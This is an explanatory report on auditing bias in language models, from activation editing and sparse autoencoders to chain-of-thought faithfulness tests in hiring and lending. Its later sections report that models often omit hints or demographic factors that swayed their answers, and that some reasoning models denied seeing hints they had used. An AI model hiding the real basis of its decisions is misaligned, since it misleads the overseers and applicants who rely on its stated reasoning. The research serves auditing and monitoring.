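*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) illustrates the test with occupations and gendered words. The cosines in this table are invented.

| Target word | Average cosine with "he" and "man" | Average cosine with "she" and "woman" | s |
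|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (X) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| programmer (X) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| teacher (Y) | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

The averages are 0.20 for X and −0.20 for Y, and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the effect size is 0.40/0.22, or about 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. To test whether chance could explain the result, researchers reshuffle the target words between X and Y many times and count how often the difference is at least as large.

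On real embeddings, the test found that flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the human version, which had 32 participants. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one reflects variation between words and the other variation between people. The same method found that words such as "brother" and "father" were closer to science than the corresponding female words. This was early evidence that a system can pick up human prejudices from ordinary, unlabelled text.

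The effect size is only relative. If s were 0.4 higher for all four occupations, all of them, including "nurse", would be closer to the male words, but the effect size would still be 1.8. The test also only measures associations, using word lists and a table of vectors. It doesn't check whether any system using those vectors treats people differently.

Testers also have to suspect a bias before they can test for it. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) notes that an expert in the United States might not think to test for caste, and so miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. It presents an algorithm that groups names and words and generates the tests automatically. Crowd workers confirmed that the biases it found in three public embeddings largely matched human stereotypes.

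### Associations in models that refuse to answer

Many models decline to complete a hateful sentence, so a more recent audit measures associations through a model's output probabilities, without requiring it to write an answer. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, took 1,000 hateful or stereotyped statements, such as one about controlling the world, and replaced the group in each with a blank. They listed possible groups and used SHAP to calculate how much the statement's descriptive words contributed to the probability of each group.

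For each statement, the researchers converted these contributions into shares that add up to 1, then averaged the shares over all statements. They call a model unbiased if every group ends up with the same share. They measure the overall departure from equality as:

bias = sum over groups g of B(g) × log(n × B(g))

B(g) is the average share of group g, and n is the number of groups. The result is 0 if all shares are equal and log n if one group gets everything.

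The audit covered Mistral 7B, two generations of Llama and two of Gemma. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B failed to fill in the blank when asked directly, but the method still produced scores for them. Jews were among the three highest-scoring groups in four of the five models. Gemma 2 scored much higher than its predecessor for both Jews and Muslims, so newer models were not always better. Llama 3 was the least biased overall, and the five models ranked in the same order on two separate sets of statements.

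These scores are hard to interpret as prejudice. To check the method, Dutta and colleagues showed that the word "Holocaust" contributed most to "Jews", which is a correct historical association. A high score on a slur could likewise mean that the model has learned whom the slur targets, which would be useful for content moderation. The audit did not test whether the models make worse decisions about the groups with high scores. It also did not look inside the models, although it required more detailed access to output probabilities than most commercial services offer.

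### Probes and concept vectors

To look inside a model, researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They feed the model texts with known labels, such as CVs from men and women, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. This gives an accuracy figure and, for a simple probe, a direction in the space of activations.

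Jin and Harrasse stress that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Activations also contain so many numbers that a probe can often separate texts even when their labels are random. The evidence that a model uses the information is stronger if its answers change when researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations.

Concept activation vectors offer a partial check for bias inside a model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced them for image classifiers. The user collects examples of a concept, and a probe finds the direction in the model's activations that separates them from other examples. The user then computes whether a small move in that direction would raise the model's score for a particular answer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters when a model recognises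 a doctor. Anyone with access to the model can define a concept afterwards with examples, even if the developers didn't plan for it. But the calculation covers only tiny changes, so it may not predict what would happen if the concept were missing altogether.

Instead of training a probe, researchers now often subtract average activations. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used this method to study how models represent a user's expertise. They averaged a model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences written by supposed beginners. The difference is a direction for expertise, and the position of the model's activations along it gives an expertise score for any user.

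The researchers checked the direction by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations while it runs. Adding the vector made the answers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier to read. In a hiring task, Gemma 2 2B recommended 50% of candidates without steering, 75% with the vector added and 25% with it subtracted.

The researchers then asked the models 2,000 professional questions and added a remark about the user's sex, race or income. These remarks changed the expertise score, although they contained no information about expertise. The changes did not follow a single stereotype. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers barely changed with race or sex, but it did change with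 income.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of outputs underestimate bias. They found that the models represent some groups as more expert than others, and that shifting this representation of expertise far enough changes the models' answers. But they do not show that the differences between groups, which are much smaller, would ever change an answer.

### Hiring tests with realistic details

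*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that such directions affect decisions. Karvonen and Marks began with an ordinary paired test, using 111 real IT CVs with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version that asked only whether to interview the candidate, the models showed almost no difference between groups, as earlier studies had found.

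The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding Meta's details widened Mistral Small 24B's racial gap from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all settings, interview rates differed by up to 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and by up to 15 with particular instructions.

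All the gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Bai and colleagues found the opposite when they made GPT-4 choose between people for executive and secretarial jobs. The researchers who measured these gaps suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing them, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it. Discrimination law protects white and male applicants too, so an employer could not dismiss these results as harmless.

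Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the gap with Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. None of the reasoning the researchers checked mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed.

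Removing names from the CVs would not have solved the problem. The researchers tested anonymous CVs that listed membership of a college alumni network. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this result alone does not prove that the models inferred race.

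### Editing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks next changed the activations of four models whose weights are public. They took the average activations for two groups in a separate set of artificial texts and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling the result to allow for numbers that naturally vary more, they had a direction u for race and another for gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' positions along each direction. While the model read a CV, they replaced every activation v with:

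v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) for CVs with Black names and (1, 2) for those with white names. The groups differ only in the first number, so u is (1, 0) and b is 3. Activations of (4.5, 7) and (0.5, 7) would both become (3, 7). Every CV gets the same neutral value on the race direction, and the rest of its activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and every word.

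The edit typically reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It worked with different companies' details and with the top-10% rule. It also shrank the gaps between colleges, even though the artificial texts had signalled race in other ways, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the colleges. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, cited by Karvonen and Marks, only halved the bias in two smaller models and often failed when the prompt changed.

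The cost varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics.

| Model | Points lost | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

The average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. A cruder edit that set the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. One exam can't rule out damage to other abilities, such as noticing that a job advertisement discriminates.

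This experiment is a stronger test of cause than steering, because it removes a difference that was already there and the gap in decisions disappears too. But the researchers compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, and most prompts lacked a job description. The edit also doesn't change the rest of the application, so if an employer's prompt told the model to prefer candidates from certain districts, the groups could still have unequal interview rates.

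### Equal mortgage approvals with different activations

A model can also give equal results while its activations differ between groups. In the draft paper *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann, writing in a personal capacity, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.3% of the applications with typically white names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from close to zero in the first layer until the second-to-last layer, then almost vanished in the last.

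To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations of 32 approved applications with white names. In some of the middle layers, this turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing approved applications with Black names towards the average for white names had little effect. In Qwen 2.5 14B the asymmetry was in the opposite direction, and in Llama 3.1 8B steering did not reliably reverse decisions.

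Multiplying the vector by 40 creates activations far outside the range a name would cause, so the experiment shows that the direction can change decisions but not that it does so in normal use. The researchers also made a comparison vector from names within the same racial group, and it had much less effect. But that vector was also much shorter, which would account for part of the difference.

Even so, a lender might take the result as a warning. The hiring experiments showed that a model that treats candidates equally under one prompt may not do so under a more realistic one, and a model that still represents race has the information it would need to discriminate.

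### When a model reads "black" as a colour

Sun and colleagues used activations to investigate why models pass direct questions about prejudice but fail word-association tests. They compared two versions of Llama 3 70B, one with and one without the training that teaches acceptable behaviour. When asked whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words, the version without this training gave biased answers 50% of the time and the version with it 8%. When the models had to pair the words themselves, the version with this training was more biased. It paired "black" with these words in 91% of cases, compared with 64% for the other version and 50% for random pairing.

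The researchers suspected that the trained model was representing "black" and "white" as colours, and so did not apply the caution about race it had learned. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the association task into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour, then measured how much this raised the probability of "color" compared with "race".

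For the trained model, the difference was 0.188, almost the same as when the original prompt explicitly identified the words as colours (0.189). With names such as DeShawn and Jake, it was −0.345, which means the model recognised race. The untrained model's difference was close to zero in every case, so it favoured neither meaning.

If failing to recognise race causes the bias, making the model recognise it should help. The researchers took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the association task. The share of biased pairings fell from 97% to 71%. Inserting them worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18. The researchers also trained the model further on 431 examples that paired ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" with answers that treated the words as race. This reduced the share to 42% and also reduced bias on direct questions.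 But when the researchers retrained all the layers, the model failed to give a clear answer to 17% of the questions in a standard bias test, compared with under 1% before. Retraining only the early layers kept this to 4%.

This remedy is the reverse of the one in the hiring study, where removing information about race reduced the bias. The results are compatible because the models failed in different ways. The hiring models acted on race, which the names made clear, while the model in the association task did not recognize that the words could refer to people. When the task used names instead, the trained model gave the bad words to the Black names only 38.5% of the time, a skew in the same direction as the hiring results.

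The explanation may not extend far beyond these words, because few other group labels are as ambiguous. For example, the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found involved no such label. Sun and colleagues studied only Llama 3 and warn against generalising too much from such findings.

### Splitting activations into components

All the methods so far start with a concept the researcher has chosen. The alternative of reading the model's individual numbers, or neurons, one by one rarely works because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. One neuron may therefore respond to both Japan and sadness, in an example from Jin and Harrasse.

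A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes in an activation x and rewrites it as a sum of many possible components, of which only a few are active at once:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that component in the current text, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, and the penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then read the texts in which a component is most active and name the component accordingly, such as "female pronouns". They usually call these components features, which is confusing because the word also refers to inputs such as income.

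In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these components to trace how a model reaches an answer. For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, they trained autoencoders with 64 times as many components as each activation has numbers. The autoencoders still failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

To find out whether a component causes an answer, they compare two inputs and calculate its indirect effect:

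indirect effect = output for input 1 with the component set to its value for input 2 − normal output for input 1

Suppose a model gives "nurse" a score of 2.0 for a woman's biography. Resetting one component to the value it has for the same biography written about a man lowers the score to 0.8. This change of −1.2 is the component's indirect effect, and it shows that the component pushes the model towards "nurse" for women. Repeating this for every component would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects with gradients. They keep the components with the largest effects and the connections between them, and call the result a circuit.

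The researchers then test the circuit's faithfulness by replacing everything outside it with average values. A score of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything averaged. When the task was to choose between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 components and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But a circuit small enough for the researchers to label by hand, with 86 parts, had a faithfulness of just 0.21, so even in a tiny model, an explanation that people can read in full may leave out most of what happens.

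### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that used Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses. They chose the worst possible training data, in which gender predicted occupation perfectly, so the classifier could fit the data equally well by learning either one.

The researchers found the components that most affected the classifier's output, and a person judged which had nothing to do with the job. The researchers then set those components to zero and tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. On this data, the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender 50% of the time.

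| Classifier | Correct occupation | Output matches gender | Correct occupation, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant components removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. After the edit and some retraining on the same biased data, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. This matters for employers whose records contain few women in some jobs and few men in others, since they may have no balanced data to train on. Removing individual neurons instead raised accuracy to only 41.5% for the group the classifier handled worst.

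The person who judged the components had to recognise gender, though not name it in advance. Gender and nursing are easy to tell apart, but with a component for career breaks, someone would have to decide whether it measures experience or motherhood. An auditor faces the same judgement with a postcode.

The method can also miss a bias. Tripathy and Buckmann applied ready-made autoencoders to four layers of Gemma 3 and found no components for race, although steering had shown that the activations contained relevant information. They suggest that this information may be spread across many components, or that autoencoders with 16,000 components are too small to isolate it. A developer who reported finding no race component would therefore have given a regulator little reassurance.

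### Where researchers have located bias

Reviews from 2026 suggest that gender bias is easier to locate than other kinds. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing internal mechanisms, describes evidence that sometimes links gender bias to a few attention heads in the later layers. Attention heads move information between words. One team reduced gender bias by retraining only those heads. Demographic and cultural biases were often more spread out. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that most studies find bias neurons in the final layers, though in some models they also occur in early layers.

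Language models differ in how they represent race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that information about race and ethnicity was distributed over many components, and that some models emphasised geography or language while others emphasised culture or history. An auditor therefore cannot use a list of components from one model to search another.

According to *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), earlier work on GPT-2 and Llama 2 found that the components behind demographic and gender bias can shift with further training and overlap with components used for other tasks. A bank that trains a model further on its own loan files would therefore have to search for these components again, and removing them might impair the model's performance on other tasks.

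Newer tools trace components from layer to layer. Jin and Harrasse describe cross-layer transcoders, which imitate part of the model's computation with sparse components, and attribution graphs, which map how those components influence one another and the answer. The graphs describe the imitation, so researchers still have to intervene in the original model to confirm what they find. Hundreds of components can be active for a single prompt, so researchers also have to cut the graph down to make it readable.

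### Use in audits

In practice, all the methods that work on activations require the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. Karvonen and Marks could measure the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could edit only the open models. An employer that rents a commercial model can likewise measure the gaps but not edit the model.

Researchers disagree about how much weight audits should give these methods. Fuentes and Mueller want auditors to examine internal representations as well as outputs, and so do Tripathy and Buckmann. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which reviews ways of reducing bias, notes that methods based on a model's internals are not yet as widely used as the alternatives.

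These methods are not yet ready to serve as pass-or-fail tests of legal compliance. Nobody has established how large a difference between activations is acceptable, and the result depends on the layer, the steering strength and the autoencoder size, so a company could choose settings that show very little bias. Discrimination law is also concerned with how people are treated, and a difference in activations does not harm applicants unless it affects a decision.

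Internal evidence can help auditors decide what to test next. If an auditor finds that a hiring model represents race strongly, they should not end the audit just because one simple prompt produces equal interview rates across racial groups. They can repeat the paired test with the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and selection rules, and check whether the decisions differ by race.

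## Whether a model's stated reasoning reveals its biases

Reading activations takes access and expertise, but anyone can read what a language model writes. Many models now produce a chain of thought before they answer. In a loan case, the chain of thought might go through the applicant's income, debts and credit score before reaching a decision. A bank could send this to a refused applicant almost unedited, and it looks like the explanation a regulator would want, but its value depends on whether it mentions what influenced the decision.

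### An output, not a record of the computation

A model generates its chain of thought word by word, like any other text, and nothing in this process checks that the words match the calculations behind them. The chain of thought can still affect the model's decision, because the model uses what it has already written as it continues. But information in an application the model is judging can also affect the decision without appearing in the chain of thought.

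*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some components added approximate values while others calculated the sum. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying. In another case, a model gave the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without noting the change. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches arise partly because many components of a model work in parallel, while a written explanation goes one step at a time. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to understand the model.

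### From stereotype questions to planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's chain of thought can leave out a stereotype that influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 short stories about two people, such as a Black man and a white man, and asked which of them had done something wrong. The stories contained only weak evidence, and the researchers swapped it between the two people and asked again. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched its answer. Sometimes the models chose the person who fitted the stereotype both times. Their reasoning gave weight to a detail in one version and dismissed it in the other, without mentioning the stereotype.

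In most later studies, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that even denied seeing hints they had used.

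*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The rate varied with the hint but had no clear link to the model's size.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged when followed |
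|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly. Judging the same responses differently raised the average across all models from 69.7% to 82.6%. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a company that quotes only one such figure for its model.

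Young also searched the models' thinking and final answers separately for keywords. The thinking referred to the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A regulator who receives only the final answer may miss an influence that the model mentioned in its thinking.

Models that work as agents can also be influenced by documents they retrieve. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They supplied either a summary of the user's political leanings or raw messages that revealed them, and put this material either in the user's request or in the result of a tool, such as an email search. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning included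 a decision to follow that preference.

Every model recorded this less often when it had to infer the preference, and less often when the material came from a tool than when it came from the request. The gap between request and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. A hiring agent that reads a manager's emails might absorb a prejudice in the same way, though the study did not test discrimination.

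### An automated search for unstated biases

Planted hints are artificial, and researchers know in advance what to look for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search instead for unstated biases that nobody planted. These are factors that shift a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought. Their program automates the paired test, including the choice of what to vary, and needs only the model's outputs.

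The program starts by sorting a set of applications into ten groups and picking three from each. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased person, such as gender or tone. For each concept, it writes one instruction for making the concept more prominent in an application and another for removing or reversing it. In the loan task, this process produced 256 concepts, and 152 remained after removal of duplicates and of concepts whose variations changed too much else in the application.

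The program then runs the tested model on unaltered applications and drops any concept that appears as a reason in more than 30% of the model's responses. For each remaining concept, a language model writes two versions of every application, and the tested model decides on both. The program begins with 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. It stops early when a result is already clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant, which cuts the cost by about a third.

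To find out whether a concept affects decisions, the program uses McNemar's test, which ignores all pairs in which both versions got the same decision. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the version that promotes the concept, and c the number in which it accepted only the other version. If the concept makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. The usual form of the test calculates:

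(b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 30 flips in one direction and 10 in the other, the value is 400/40 = 10, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Testing many concepts creates false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4, 84 loan concepts reached this stage, and at the 5% level about four would look significant even if none had any effect. The program therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of concepts. Each concept's p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the concept makes no difference, had to be below about 0.0006.

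At each stage, another language model also reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped. If the reasoning cites the concept as a reason for the decision in more than 30% of these cases, the program drops the concept. Repeating a fact from the application does not count. The exact threshold matters little, because models usually cite a concept either most of the time or hardly ever. Only about 8% of the citation rates fell between 20% and 40%.

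To check the program, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases. The program found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was supposed to hide, and correctly left out all 40 that the model was supposed to state openly. But in five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time and an ethnic bias only twice, so a bias that is missing from the results may still exist.

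### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using 1,336 inputs from Karvonen and Marks's hiring study. They also decided on 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications.

In one loan test, the two versions of each application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, a net gain of about 93 approvals over 2,500 pairs. The p-value was 0.0000009, far below the significance threshold. By McNemar's formula, these figures imply that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it.

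Those 130 pairs show why a single reversed decision proves little. The model's answers are partly random, and it decided on each version only once, so many decisions would have reversed whatever the sentence said. The evidence that religion mattered is the imbalance across all the pairs.

Claude's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. It does not cite religion in the pair of responses that the researchers print as an example. Both responses discuss the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treats it as an insurmountable problem and the other finds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighs it. Either response on its own would look like an ordinary credit decision.

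In another pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude suspected fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan.

### Which way the decisions shifted

The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the acceptance rate and how many of the seven models showed the effect. It includes only unstated biases. The ranges cover different ways of signalling the same factor, such as changing a name or a pronoun.

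| Factor | Hiring | Loans | University admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 2.8–5.1 (5 models) | 1.5–2.8 (5 models) | 2.6–6.0 (3 models) |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 2.7–5.1 (5 models) | 2.0–6.0 (2 models) | 2.6–5.8 (4 models) |
| Minority religion | none found | 3.7 (1 model) | none found |
| Speaking Spanish | 4.0 (1 model) | none found | none found |
| Good English | none found | 2.1–4.8 (3 models) | none found |
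| Formal tone | none found | 3.3–4.4 (2 models) | none found |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Excluding Grok, the counts were 22 to 0 and 21 to 0, although many of these results come from testing the same attribute in the same model, so they are not independent. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for prejudice, but they have no direct evidence for this.

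A broader hiring study by Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, covered 29 models and 177 US occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. But they selected disabled candidates 6% less often. In ten pairs of models with and without this training, the training strengthened all three effects.

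Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions, which is not automatically unfair. Good English is a reasonable requirement for some jobs, but a lender would struggle to justify denying someone a loan over spelling mistakes. In a small follow-up with other models, speaking Spanish raised acceptance more than speaking French or German did, which hints that the models were responding partly to ethnicity and not only to a useful skill. For race, sex and religion, the law largely settles whether a shift is unfair, because it protects majority groups too.

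Biases that models state openly can be much larger than unstated ones. In a follow-up hiring test, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the program did not count this as an unstated bias because 79% of the responses cited it. Grok had few unstated biases partly because its reasoning mentions demographic details so often. One race-related concept appeared in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan cases, Grok's responses sometimes added that such details were irrelevant. A model may therefore have fewer unstated biases simply because its reasoning mentions more details.

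Training a model to reason at length did not clearly help in the loan task. QwQ-32B, which has such training, and a standard model built on the same base each had three unstated biases. In both, about 97% of the concepts that the program found to affect decisions came up in the reasoning too often to count as unstated, but the exceptions were ethnicity, gender and formal tone. The improvement is easier to see with planted hints, which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 59% of the time in one study, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. On ordinary prompts, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found reasoning models generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

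### Tasks that need written reasoning

Some researchers, including Emmons and colleagues (2025), reply that stated reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to reach an answer. A model can use a name or a simple hint without needing to write about it. But if it can reach an answer only by working through several steps in writing, a monitor should be able to read those steps.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives strong evidence that a model's stated reasoning can reveal what influenced its answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The models could decipher some of the clues only by writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found just three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. An automated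 detector that read the reasoning recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue of any kind, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. But the models often failed to mention simple clues.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any summary has to leave things out. When they sampled a small Gemma model's reasoning 16 times, the chance that at least one version mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. Repeated sampling hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual markings. The distinction is sound, but it is little help to an applicant, who gets only one explanation, which may omit a legally forbidden factor that influenced the decision.

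Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument on medical diagnoses. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to choose between ten thyroid conditions, and kept only the cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then compared its answers with and without the patient's sex in the record. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with this information and p₀ the share without it, the information must have influenced at least this share of the correct diagnoses:

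R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right 50% of the time with the information and 40% without it, R is 20%. The average R for sex was 19%, yet the reasoning almost never used the patient's sex as a factor. A factor can therefore affect an answer that depends on written reasoning without appearing in that reasoning. This result is not evidence of discrimination, because sex can be medically relevant.

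When the researchers added the patient's sex only at the point where the model had settled on its answer, this produced only about 7% of the full effect. This suggests that sex mostly influenced the diagnosis by subtly changing the written reasoning, rather than being taken into account only at the end. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to become visible only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. They studied models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

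A model can act on many of the biases that concern regulators without writing out intermediate steps. For example, it can respond to an applicant's first name without writing anything about it. If it had to look up applicants' postcodes and compare them with a list of districts to avoid, though, its reasoning would probably show this.

### What an official may infer from a clean rationale

When a rationale mentions only income and debts, an official can infer that the model is able to justify the decision on those grounds, but not that the applicant's sex, ethnicity or religion made no difference. Such a rationale also does not establish "the procedure and principles actually applied", which the CJEU requires companies to explain.

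The official can still use the rationale to check facts, such as whether the model misread an income or confused two debts. Comparing rationales for similar applicants reveals more, because it can show that the same debt ratio ruled out one person and not another. The official should ask for the full chain of thought as well as the final answer. If the chain of thought mentions a forbidden factor, that is a good reason to investigate, but not proof that the factor affected the decision.

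To find out whether religion matters, the official needs a paired test with enough applications. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if the decision changes in a fifth of the pairs, a test of one concept on 200 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 9 percentage points. Detecting a 3-point shift with the same reliability takes about 1,600 pairs, and more if the official tests many concepts at once.

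## Tracing a bias back to the human data

Explanations and paired tests can show that a finished model relies on an address or a name, but not whether the decisions, texts and ratings it learned from were sound. A faithful explanation of how the model predicts a label does not show whether the label itself is wrong.

### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year from the previous year's insurance claims,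 using data that included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The product predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia were also more severe.

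This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

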